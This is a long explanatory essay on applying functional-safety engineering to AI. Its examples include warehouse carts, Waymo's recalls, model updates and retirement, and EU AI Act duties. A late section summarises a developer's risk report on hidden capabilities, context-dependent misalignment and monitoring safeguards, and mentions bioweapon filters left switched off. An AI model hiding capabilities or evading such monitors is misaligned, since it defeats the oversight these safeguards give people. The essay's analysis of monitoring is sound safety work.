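Most people 2.5 m from a cart aren't walking into it, but the limiter treats them all as if they were. A 60 m trip with people nearby throughout would take a minute instead of 30 seconds. TR 5469 warns that with overly simple limits, the whole system can end up behaving like the limiter, and the factory then gains little from using AI.

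Managers may therefore want to relax the assumptions. If they halve the assumed walking speed to 0.8 m/s, the distance needed at 2 m/s falls from 4.4 m to 3.2 m and the cart can go faster more often. Changing the assumed speed deserves the same impact analysis as any other change to a safety function, and the person responsible for output shouldn't make that decision.

The limiter also needs its own sensor. If the factory saved money by taking the distance from the planner's camera network, the limiter would miss the worker in the dark coat too. The battery monitor that Skoglund and colleagues describe could have the same problem if one faulty sensor supplied both the monitor and the neural network.

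A separate scanner avoids that problem, but one that scans along the floor may detect the feet of a ladder and miss the worker's legs higher up. It may also miss a load that sticks out from a shelf. The scanner can't distinguish a person from a pallet, so the cart has to slow down for both.

### When stopping is dangerous

Suppose the cart's route crosses a 4 m lane used by forklift trucks. The cart is 1 m long, so at 1 m/s it needs five seconds to clear the lane. While it is crossing, a worker steps out on the far side and the limiter stops the cart. A forklift comes round a corner 10 m away at 4 m/s and will reach the cart in 2.5 seconds unless its driver brakes.

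By following its rule, the limiter has created a different hazard. Its designers treated standing still as the safe state, which is correct almost everywhere in the factory but not in this lane.

They can fix part of the problem by adding a rule for entering the lane. The cart may start to cross only if no forklift can arrive in the next five seconds and the far side has enough clear space that the cart won't have to stop. TR 5469 makes a similar point that monitors for moving systems must act while the system can still reach a safe state.

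This does not cover a worker who steps out after the cart has entered. At that point, there may be no command that keeps the cart far enough from both the worker and the forklift. The designers could add a traffic light that stops forklifts whenever a cart is in the lane, so that the cart can again stop safely. They could also give the cart a fixed manoeuvre, such as reversing out slowly, with a rear scanner to check that the way is clear.

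Someone has to make these choices before the cart goes into service. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues in *Physical AI Safety* that automation teams must define approved exit states for autonomous robots, so that withdrawing a robot's authorisation produces the correct response. For the cart, the approved state might be "stop" in an aisle and "leave the lane, then stop" at the crossing.

Every such exception makes the limiter more complicated. It now has to detect the lane, any approaching forklifts and a clear way out, whereas the original rule took one line and engineers could test it thoroughly in a day. If the limiter has to choose among many exits in a crowded factory, it becomes a planner, and its developers face some of the difficulties it was meant to avoid.

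### Back-up controllers and their monitors

Engineers can also keep a simple controller in reserve. The cart might have one that follows a painted line at 0.5 m/s, with a monitor that switches to it when the learned planner appears to be failing. For some machines, the backup can be as simple as turning off the power.

A monitor can check whether the planner's commands stay within fixed bounds, whether the camera images resemble the training data, or whether signals inside the network suggest uncertainty. The last two checks are harder than the limiter's task because the monitor has to judge whether the planner is likely to be wrong.

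TR 5469 describes several limits on detection. Simple bounds on inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when the input is as complex as an image. Tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. Networks can also give wrong answers with high confidence, so a monitor that relies on the planner's confidence will miss some of the planner's worst mistakes.

If the monitor catches 90% of the planner's dangerous commands, it reduces their rate by a factor of ten, the smallest reduction in the SIL 1 range. It would have to catch 99.8% to match the factor of 500 required of the reactor's trip.

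Under the formula used for SILs, a monitor must catch about 300 dangerous commands in a row to demonstrate even a 99% detection rate, and retraining the planner can make that result out of date. TR 5469 lists performance benchmarks among the things to consider when developing a monitor, but a score on a public benchmark is weak evidence of how well the monitor will work on one factory's cart.

False alarms matter too. The planner issues 36,000 commands an hour, so a monitor that wrongly rejects one in 1,000 will switch to the back-up up to 36 times an hour. The factory can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor will then miss more real dangers.

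The switch also has to happen in time. If the cart is moving at 2 m/s and the back-up takes over when an approaching worker is 3 m away, braking comes too late. TR 5469 suggests using barrier functions to trigger the switch. The monitor then works more like the limiter and relies less on estimating when the planner is wrong.

A monitor can be a learned model, but that brings back the original problem. If it decides when to switch, it is part of the safety function at level A1, and its developers have to justify its class and show that it is independent enough of the planner. One option is to train a smaller network on the planner's outputs to predict how reliable they are. This may be useful, but the two are hard to call independent if neither has learned from examples of dark coats.

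### Several models instead of one

Redundancy means giving the same task to several components and comparing or combining their answers. Suppose two networks look for people, each misses one person in 100, and either can stop the cart. Both would miss the same person once in 10,000 cases if their mistakes were independent, but once in 1,000 if one network also fails in a tenth of the cases where the other does.

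Shared mistakes can be common even in conventional software, as they were in the 27-version experiment that Butler and Finelli cite. To reduce them, TR 5469 suggests varying the development teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors, hardware and type of AI. It also suggests simulating the system to show that redundant networks don't fail from a common cause, but a simulation can rule out only the causes it includes.

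Engineers testing the combination may deliberately include rare, severe situations more often than they occur in everyday use. This is a good way to find serious failures, but anyone using the resulting error rate to estimate the everyday rate has to adjust it first.

Combining the camera network with the laser scanner moves the safety duty to a conventional part if the scanner alone can stop the cart and engineers rate the scanner as if the network were not there. The network may then provide extra protection, for example by noticing a worker about to step out from behind a shelf. Using several learned models for redundancy does not move the duty, because none of them is a conventional part.

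### Writing down the safe set

Limiters work for the cart because engineers can describe its safe set with two measurable quantities, distance and speed. The reactor has a pressure limit, and the battery has limits on voltage and temperature. In each case, engineers know roughly how the measurement relates to harm and what action will bring the system back within its limits.

Many AI systems produce text or code, and nobody can write a comparable rule for that kind of output. Conventional software can enforce only part of what people want from these systems.

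| Output | What a conventional limiter can enforce | What it can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | A maximum daily dose | Whether the drug suits this patient, or whether a warning is missing |
| Software | Which files, memory and networks a program can use | Whether the program does what its users need |
| Persuasive messages | How many messages go out, and to whom | Whether a true statement will mislead this reader |

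A limiter on medical advice could block doses too high for any adult. The highest dose it allowed could still harm someone with liver disease, and a lower limit that protected everyone might leave most patients without effective treatment. The cart's conservatism problem is worse here because the limiter has no simple measurement to use in adjusting the limit for each patient.

Isolating software prevents only some of the harm it can do. An isolated environment can prevent a generated program from deleting other files, much as separation keeps the optimiser away from the trip. But the program could stay within its limits and still calculate the wrong dose for a hospital. Isolation doesn't help there, because the harm comes from a doctor using the answer. Engineers can check the calculation if somebody has written down what the program should do.

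TR 5469 acknowledges that technical supervision may not be feasible for highly complex decisions or for systems that have learned new behaviour. It considers a human supervisor as an alternative, perhaps with a simulation that shows the likely results of each decision, but warns that this may not reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, a driver doesn't understand why an automated car is going so slowly and takes over, unaware of black ice on the road.

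The supervisor's task may be even harder when the AI gives advice. A doctor can check a suggested dose against a reference book, but a patient who asks the same question at home is both the supervisor and the person the safeguard is supposed to protect, and usually can't tell whether the answer is right.

Developers can still limit some of the consequences. A bank might let an AI assistant prepare payments but use conventional software to block any above $500. This works because software can check the amount and the bank controls the transfer. The limit doesn't protect a customer who follows the assistant's bad investment advice and pays through another bank. Such limits are especially hard to design for general-purpose models because their developers don't know all their uses in advance.

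## Monitoring, updating and retiring AI systems in service

The later phases of IEC 61508 suit a machine that stays the same until somebody decides to change it. The operator keeps a log, and every change starts with a request. A trained model can become less safe without any such request, because the world around it changes. Its developer may also replace it every few weeks in every car or hospital that uses it.

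### How a validated model goes out of date

Suppose the carmaker's detector misses one walking pedestrian in 1,000, but one electric scooter rider in 100. When the car goes on sale, 1% of the people it meets are on scooters, so the detector misses about 1.1 people in 1,000. Three years later the share is 20%, and the detector misses 2.8 in 1,000. The risk has more than doubled without any change to the car.

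Engineers call changes in a system's surroundings after certification *drift*. In *ARC-2*, a proposal for supervising robots after approval, Eide and Holt (2026) separate drift from changes in the system itself. If a robot's behaviour departs from what assessors certified, Eide and Holt would reduce what it may do. If its surroundings have changed instead, they would recertify it for the new conditions or redefine where it may work. The distinction is useful because it makes somebody responsible for monitoring the streets as well as the car. But recertification takes time, so a carmaker that knows its detector misses scooters should probably restrict the function in the meantime.

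Retraining the detector with pictures of scooters is the obvious remedy, but it can also change the detector's answers to unrelated pictures.

A model that keeps learning while in use is even harder to control. TR 5469, the report adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, warns that continuous improvement undermines verification and validation, because the model gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. The model also encounters common situations far more often than rare ones, so it may get better at detecting pedestrians at crossings in daylight while getting worse at detecting people in dark coats at dusk.

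### One update, step by step

Suppose the carmaker retrains the detector and wants to send it to all 200,000 cars. Under IEC 61508's modification procedure, the team would start with a request and an impact analysis, then repeat every phase the change affects.

The request and the records still work well. *Configuration control* means knowing which version of everything is in use. For a trained model, this includes the weights, the training data, the labelling instructions and the loss function. A short fingerprint calculated from the weights changes if any weight does, so the team can tell which model was in a car when it crashed. Eide and Holt point out that fingerprints are less useful for models that keep learning, because the fingerprint changes all the time.

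Impact analysis suffers most. An analyst normally starts with the changed part and follows its connections to other parts. This method can fail even when the change has a clear location, as shown by an error that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described in its recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on.

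The danger came from combining the new prediction method with the older feature. An analyst who examined either one alone could have missed it, because the new method might have looked like an improvement and the older feature had not changed. For learned components, it therefore seems safer to start the impact analysis from the list of hazards and check, for each hazard, whether the car might now behave differently.

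*Regression tests*, which repeat old tests on new software, still work for behaviour that somebody thought to test. The team should compare the old and new detectors picture by picture as well as by their totals. An update that reduces the number of people missed in a test set from 100 to 80 could still miss 40 people the old detector found, perhaps all of them cyclists. Testers should also keep some pictures from the developers, who will otherwise tend to choose whichever model happens to do best on a familiar test.

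The last protection is *staged release*, which sends the update to a few cars first. The table uses the earlier fleet, which drives about 5.5 million km a day with the function on, and the limit of one missed pedestrian per 10 million km. It assumes a bad update that misses one pedestrian per million km.

| Cars updated | Missed pedestrians with the bad update | Time to drive 30 million km |
|---|---|---|
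| 1% | One every 18 days | 18 months |
| 10% | One every two days | 8 weeks |
| 100% | Five or six a day | 5 to 6 days |

Releasing an update to a few cars first limits the harm, but it can't show within a reasonable time that the update meets the target. It mainly catches errors that are frequent or very obvious. Staged release works better if the team also counts more common warning signs, such as drivers braking suddenly, and if somebody can return the cars to the previous version.

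### Approving changes before they exist

Repeating a full assessment for every update could make companies slow to fix known faults. Since a change in the law in December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can avoid this problem by approving a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. The manufacturer may then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

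The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things in such a plan. Take an invented program that looks for bleeding in brain scans:

1. **A description of the changes.** The manufacturer will retrain the program once a year to handle new makes of scanner.
2. **A protocol for making them.** This covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It might require the new version to find at least 95% of bleeds, and to do no worse than the original in any age group.
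3. **An impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

If a retrained version detects only 94% of bleeds, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release it. If it detects 96% and passes the other tests, the manufacturer can release it to hospitals without another application. A version that also detects tumours has a new intended use, so it needs its own review.

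The main advantage is that the manufacturer and the FDA agree on the pass mark before the manufacturer has a finished update it wants to sell. The FDA gives up its check on each version in exchange for control over how the manufacturer makes them. This is reasonable if the plan is narrow, but with a broad plan the FDA would be approving changes that nobody can yet describe.

If each yearly version is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the previous one, ten acceptable updates could take the program from 95% to 85%. Comparing every version with the original prevents this.

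Such a plan might not have caught Waymo's error with school buses. A protocol for updating the prediction method might have required tests of predictions only, and those could well have improved. For a vehicle, the protocol would have to include tests of the whole car against all its known hazards.

Eide and Holt suggest a similar approach for models that keep learning. They would compare such a model with a range of changes approved in advance, since there is no fixed version to compare it with.

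### Keeping the safety case current

The argument that a car is safe enough also depends on facts about the world. The earlier dusk test of 3,000 encounters relied on the assumption that a car meets a pedestrian in its path at dusk once per 10,000 km.

Suppose data from customers' cars show one pedestrian encounter per 5,000 km. The allowed miss rate then falls from one pedestrian in 1,000 to one in 2,000, and the test would have needed about 6,000 encounters to demonstrate that rate. The safety case no longer holds, even though nobody has been hurt and the cars have not changed.

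To notice this, the carmaker has to connect each important assumption to a measurement, a limit and a person who must act when the measurement passes the limit. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, calls such measurements *safety performance indicators*. ISO 21448's clause on monitoring cars in use gives carmakers a reason to collect the data, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate their compliance throughout the system's life.

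Eide and Holt would base a robot's permissions on its worst confirmed behaviour, because a good average can hide a dangerous weakness. A single bad reading might come from a broken sensor, so they would not count it until a second reading or other evidence confirmed it. Any confirmed failure would become a required test for the next certification. They acknowledge that no single number can measure how far a system has moved from its approved state, so people still have to choose what to measure.

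Owners who can edit the document every week may relax a limit when a measurement crosses it, because that is the quickest way to restore the safety argument. Relaxing a limit therefore also needs independent approval.

### Waymo's freeway record in 2026

Waymo is close to a best case for monitoring and updating. It owns all the cars in these recalls, so it can stop or change them without waiting for customers. It also has two internal bodies for such decisions, a Field Safety Committee and a more senior Safety Board.

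On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs marking a freeway ramp as closed and into a construction zone. Five more did the same on April 19. A committee began reviewing the events the next day and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how it tracked and responded to closures, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) to NHTSA.

On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The committee stopped freeway driving the next day. The Safety Board decided on a recall on June 8. Waymo began updating its cars on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25.

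These were systematic failures: seven cars with the same software made the same kind of mistake on one day.

The June update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. The problem returned fourteen weeks after the restart. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. A day later, another car tried to pass police who were holding back freeway traffic.

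California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, calling the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

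Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two more recalls that Waymo filed on November 19. The second came after a collision in which a car followed a police officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

| Problem | How it came to light | Who restricted driving | Check on the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
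| School buses, from September 2025 | Waymo's monitoring found the first known case; police later issued citations | Nobody, according to the recall report; the committee ordered a quick update | Waymo tested it, and NHTSA is now reviewing it |
| Construction zones, April and May 2026 | The recall report gives only Waymo's internal review | Waymo's committee | Waymo gives no test results in the recall report |
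| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Repeated incidents, including three cars in one closure | California's DMV, then Waymo elsewhere | No final fix by November 30; Waymo must satisfy the DMV |
| Police directing traffic, 2026 | A collision | No restriction reported | Waymo finished the update on November 6 |

Waymo's power to stop its own cars worked well in the spring, when its internal committee acted within a day. In the autumn, Waymo did not halt its cars nationwide after eight incidents over five weeks, and the regulator acted first. An internal committee can react quickly, but it also has to weigh each halt against the company's business, so an outside body with its own power to stop the cars is a sensible backup. California has also added a more local power. Under rules described in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, emergency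 officials can require a company to direct its cars out of an area within two minutes.

The checks on Waymo's fixes look weaker. The April measures dealt with planned closures, but cars drove between cones in May. Cars also entered closed lanes in October, after the June update for construction zones. That update may still have reduced the rate of such incidents, but nobody outside Waymo can tell without knowing how far its cars drove on freeways. It did not solve the problem, and the public learned this only from further incidents.

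The school bus recall raises the same doubt. Waymo finished that update on November 17, 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 cars to check whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after November 2025 (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta reported six (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026, which is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone sees and reports it.

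### What the crash comparison can settle

Waymo calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 such crashes instead of 1,026. The reduction for crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95%, or about three crashes instead of 58.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's vehicles crashed less often than human drivers, with 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police (Benzinga, *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*, 2026). The study covers only about 50 million miles, from 2021 to 2024. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026).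 In Austin, Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers.

These results are good evidence that the service as a whole has prevented injuries, but much weaker evidence about construction zones. In March 2026, Waymo said its human benchmarks covered surface streets, which excludes freeways. Waymo also reported no collisions from the closed-lane incidents, so crash figures would not include them and could stay excellent even as the danger to road workers grew.

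The total also combines many versions of the software. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have a serious crash about once per 4.7 million miles. By the formula used for SILs, a new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that it beats that rate. A fleet that drives 400,000 miles a day would take five weeks to cover that distance, and it might receive another update before then.

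The published comparison can't show whether banning Waymo from freeways causes or prevents deaths, and road workers gain little from a lower average crash rate if the remaining risk falls on them. A critic could argue that the ban puts passengers back into cars with human drivers, who crash more often. That is a serious argument for keeping Waymo on city streets, where the evidence is strong and its service continued.

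### In-service duties under United Nations rules

In the US, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts after a problem appears. Countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations require approval before sale, and that approval comes with duties that continue afterwards.

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, has been in force since January 2021. It requires the manufacturer to monitor safety-related incidents, address safety gaps that appear after the cars are registered, and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the car. This gives the approving authority information that NHTSA had to collect from several sources in the school bus case.

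UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have an approved process for managing software updates, including a way to identify how the updated system depends on other systems. Such a check might have revealed the interaction between Waymo's two features, but only if the person doing it had considered school buses. If an over-the-air update fails to install, the car must return to the earlier version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer must go back to the authority with any update that affects the car's approval.

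A wider regulation would extend monitoring and reporting to automated driving in general. The UN's vehicle forum had scheduled a vote on it for June 2026. UN regulations usually take more than six months to come into force after a vote, as Regulation No. 157 on lane keeping did, so No. 157 is still the one that applies in December 2026.

### Withdrawing a model that others depend on

Decommissioning a plant's safety system can endanger a neighbour that relies on it, for example when the two share cooling pumps. An engineer can at least trace that dependence by finding the pipes. When a company hosts an AI model on its own computers, thousands of others may depend on the model, and the company may have no record of them.

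Suppose a hospital's software sends referral letters to a hosted model, which extracts the patient's allergies. When a letter doesn't mention allergies, the model leaves the field blank, and a nurse asks the patient. The provider then retires this model and redirects all requests to a newer one, which writes "no known allergies" in the blank field, so the nurse stops asking. The newer model may be better on every public test, but the switch has removed a safety check that the provider didn't know about.

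For the hospital, this retirement is a modification that the provider has made without an impact analysis. That analysis would need both the provider's knowledge of what is changing and the hospital's knowledge of why it matters. If the provider simply switched the old model off, the software would stop working, which is easier to notice but could still be dangerous on a busy ward.

Providers can also misjudge how much people depend on a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from its chat app without warning, then quickly restored it for paying users after complaints. Most of those users probably didn't rely on it for safety, but a provider can't be sure without asking.

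Keeping every old model in service forever is also a poor solution, because old models occupy expensive computers and may have faults that newer ones lack. A reasonable retirement duty would require providers to give advance notice, let customers run both versions on their own cases for a period, and not switch customers to another model without telling them. Customers whose products affect safety would have to plan for the model's absence.

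The provider should also store a retired model with its records, so that investigators can examine it after an accident. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Developers who publish a model's weights for anyone to download can't withdraw the copies afterwards. In August 2024, the company Runway deleted the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, but other users continued to offer copies.

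| | Plant safety system | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can switch it off? | The plant's operator | The provider | Each person who has a copy |
| Who knows what depends on it? | The operator and its neighbours | Each customer, for its own products | Often nobody |
| Main danger at retirement | A hazard loses its protection | Many products stop or change at once | Known faults stay in use |

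Because the developer can't reverse publication, it has to do the retirement analysis beforehand. It would have to ask what would happen if somebody found a serious fault a year later and half the users never heard of it. If the outcome would be unacceptable, the developer has to act before the first download, for instance by offering the model only as a hosted service.

A duty could still apply afterwards. The developer could state when support ends, publish known faults, and keep an address where people can report new ones. Sites that share models could mark a withdrawn version and point to its replacement. Companies that build a downloaded model into a product could record which version they used and check for such notices. A bank whose assistant contains the faulty model can still switch the assistant off, even though the developer can't. These measures wouldn't prevent someone who wants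 the old model for its faults from using it.

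## General-purpose models and the missing intended function

A pressure trip has one job, and its buyer can say what it is. The developer of a general-purpose model sells the same product to people who draft letters, write software and plan repairs in factories the developer has never heard of. This suggests an argument against applying functional safety to such models, with four premises:

1. A hazard analysis needs a defined function, setting and group of users.
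2. Developers release general-purpose models without defining them.
3. A developer therefore can't complete the early lifecycle phases, from concept to allocation.
4. A company that uses the model can define a function, but it can't inspect how the developer built the model, so it can't check the realisation phase.

If all four premises hold, nobody can complete the whole lifecycle.

### A model that schedules maintenance

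Suppose the chemical company pays for access to a hosted model and lets it schedule maintenance. The model uses technicians' notes and sensor records to prioritize jobs. It can't control the reactor's pressure trip, but it determines when technicians test the trip.

That date affects safety, because a hidden fault stays in the trip until the next test. If such faults arise at a rate λ and the tests are *T* years apart, engineers usually approximate the trip's probability of failing on demand as:

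λ*T*/2

At 0.004 hidden faults a year and one test a year, the probability is 0.002, exactly the reactor's limit. If the model keeps postponing the test because production is busy, and two years pass between tests, the probability doubles to 0.004. The vessel would then burst about once in 2,500 years instead of once in 5,000.

Premise 1 holds for this hazard. The company's analysts can find it only because they know what the schedule is for and what a late test could lead to. But some dangers don't depend on how the product is used. The supplier of liquid A doesn't know its customers' reactors, yet it can warn all of them that A is toxic and flammable. A model's developer can also find out whether its model gives dangerous help with making weapons, whoever the customers are.

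**Premise 2** is mostly true. Developers forbid some uses in their terms and suggest others in their brochures, but an analyst can't learn anything about pressure trips from a description like "plans work from written notes". However, a developer that sells a ready-made maintenance planner for refineries has defined a function, even if the planner uses a general-purpose model.

Premise 3 is right about the reactor, but developers still have early-phase work to do because they also use their own models to write code and do research. In those cases they know the function, the setting and the users. *Updates*, the news page of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, includes a January 2025 article on why models can be dangerous even before public release.

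**Premise 4** is true of a hosted model, whose weights and training data the company never sees. But companies often buy parts they can't inspect, and the company can design the system so that the model's training matters less. For example, a short conventional program could reject any schedule that leaves the trip untested for more than 12 months, and an engineer could test that program in an afternoon.

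The program wouldn't catch mistakes that no short rule can detect, such as the model ranking a technician's note that the feed valve "felt sticky" below one about a broken lamp. An engineer could read every note about safety equipment, but the company bought the model partly to avoid that work. The argument is therefore about right for the sticky valve, though it is too strong for the trip test.

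| Duties | Who could carry them out | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis, requirements, allocation | Chemical company | The developer's knowledge of how the model tends to fail |
| Planning | Chemical company | Little |
| Building the rules and permissions around the model | Chemical company or its software supplier | Little |
| Building the model | Developer | Any requirement from this plant |
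| Validation | Chemical company, using old and invented cases | Evidence about cases nobody has thought of |
| Monitoring in service | Chemical company for its plant, developer for faults that many customers share | An agreement to exchange reports |
| Modification and retirement | Both together | Advance notice and time to test |
| Independent assessment | An outside assessor | Access to the developer's staff and records |

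A contract or a law could fill most of these gaps, because one party already has what the other needs. The exceptions are the missing requirement and the missing evidence about unforeseen cases.

### Khlaaf's case for a stated domain

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf accepts much of the argument but still sees a use for safety engineering here. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she says that without a stated operating envelope, a general model has so many applications that evaluating its risk is intractable. She would therefore assess risk separately for each intended use, and she thinks it unproductive to assume that somebody must first evaluate a model for every conceivable task. She compares this to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than a "generic" vehicle.

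Each assessment would start from an operational design domain, an idea she extends from self-driving cars. The domain has five categories: the application, the people involved, the ways harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and assets such as data and equipment. Analysts would go through every category, even where they don't expect a problem, and rate each hazard by its probability and severity.

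This could help the chemical company catch a problem that an engineer thinking only about valves might miss. Khlaaf's list of protected characteristics includes language, which might prompt an analyst to ask whether the model underrates notes by technicians writing in their second language.

Khlaaf also objects to treating *value alignment* (making an AI's goals and behaviour fit human values) as a form of safety. She classes it as a system requirement, a statement of what people want the system to do. Safety work concerns the harm that could follow even if the system does what they want. A scheduler that keeps the plant running as much as possible does what its owner wants, but it may postpone the trip test to do so.

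Khlaaf's approach gives the hazard analysis to people who can do it. It helps less with the next step, working out how often the model will make a given mistake. She acknowledges that nobody can quantify these models' failures the way engineers do for control equipment.

The description of the domain can also omit conditions that affect the model's output. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, agree that every safety case should describe where the system will operate, but note that these descriptions rely on human understanding of how conditions vary. A model's output might depend on something no engineer would list, such as whether a note is in capital letters.

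Assessing each intended use also misses harm that arises outside those uses. For example, no operational design domain includes a criminal using the model to plan an attack.

### Treating the model as a part

One reply to the argument is that car suppliers already develop parts without knowing which vehicles will use them. ISO 26262 calls such a part a safety element out of context. A model's developer could likewise choose some likely uses, write down its assumptions and leave each customer to check them. For the scheduler, the developer might promise that the same version will stay available for a year and will miss at most one safety-related note in 100, on the assumption that an engineer approves every schedule.

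The promise about versions is useful and easy to check. The promise about missed notes is much weaker than it looks, because a model's error rate depends on the notes it reads and on each customer's instructions. Evidence about a chip carries over fairly well from a brake to an airbag, since the chip executes the same kinds of instruction in both. But a model's error rate on hospital records is weak evidence of how it would perform at a reactor. The method is a good way to divide up information, but the customer would still need its own evidence of performance.

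In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) try to fit a general-purpose model into ISO 26262 by building redundancy into it. Camera images and laser measurements pass through separate branches of the network, so the car can still interpret the scene if one sensor fails. Kirchner and colleagues compare this design with dividing a safety requirement between independent parts.

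A carmaker that used this design could define the function, which would remove the first premise's difficulty, and analyse its hazards. It would still have to show that the model performs the function. The branches feed into a shared representation, where one mistake could affect everything the car does next, and Kirchner and colleagues leave verifying the branches' independence to later work.

### Arguing from capabilities and safeguards

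A more radical approach is to argue that a model is safe without defining its intended function. A safety case normally covers a stated use, but developers of the most advanced models start from a catastrophe they want to prevent. They ask whether the model could cause it, whether the model would be inclined to, and whether safeguards would stop it.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues in this way in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. One section covers *misalignment*, in which a model's goals or behaviour depart from what its developers intended. Its main claims run roughly as follows:

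1. The models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they hide.
2. The misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts has a low expected harm.
5. Safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.

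The evidence for the third claim includes experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, and tests of the current models. Anthropic also claims that it has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen. Every hazard analyst has to make that claim, and it is always hard to support.

Anthropic can make this argument without knowing its customers and before it sells the model to anyone, but the conclusion is narrow. A model that could never cause a catastrophe might still miss a sticking valve, and many customers could have accidents of that size without affecting the argument. The chemical company therefore still needs an assessment of the kind Khlaaf proposes. The developer's argument covers hazards that the company cannot assess.

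The argument also gets harder to make as models become able to do the harm, because developers then have to rely more on the model's inclinations, which are difficult to measure, and on safeguards, which work only when switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months, until April 2026. A plant's operation plan has to specify when staff may bypass a protection, and a developer that relies on filters needs the same rule and somebody to check that people follow it.

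### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places legal duties on several parties along the supply chain. Its equivalent of the intended function is the *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider specifies for a system, including the context and conditions of use.

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Document the model and tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do |
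| Provider of such a model with systemic risk (Article 55) | Also evaluate the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or tampering |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage its risks, design it for human oversight and show that it complies before it goes on the market |
| Company that modifies or repurposes a system (Article 25) | Take on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, puts its own name on one, or gives another system a high-risk purpose |
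| Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26) | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep logs, and suspend use if it appears dangerous |

Article 25 fits the logic of the standards well because whoever puts a system to a dangerous use takes on the duties that go with that use. The original provider must then help with information and technical access, unless it has clearly prohibited others from turning its system into a high-risk one. A provider could therefore avoid the duty to help with one line in its terms of use.

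The same article requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, much like the interface agreement between a carmaker and its suppliers. A company that retrains a model can also become the provider of the new version. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computation used to train the original, and adjusting a model to one plant's notes would use far less.

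If the chemical company builds the maintenance scheduler on the hosted model for its own use, the company is both its provider and its deployer. But the scheduler may not count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not in chemical plants. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product such as pressure equipment, but software that only plans work probably isn't a safety component.

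The scheduler would be high-risk if it assigned jobs to technicians according to their individual behaviour or personal traits, because the Act lists such systems under employment. The company could then have to document how the model treats its staff while having no equivalent duty under the Act for the vessel. The company's older duties would remain, including those in EU law on major accidents if the plant holds enough dangerous material.

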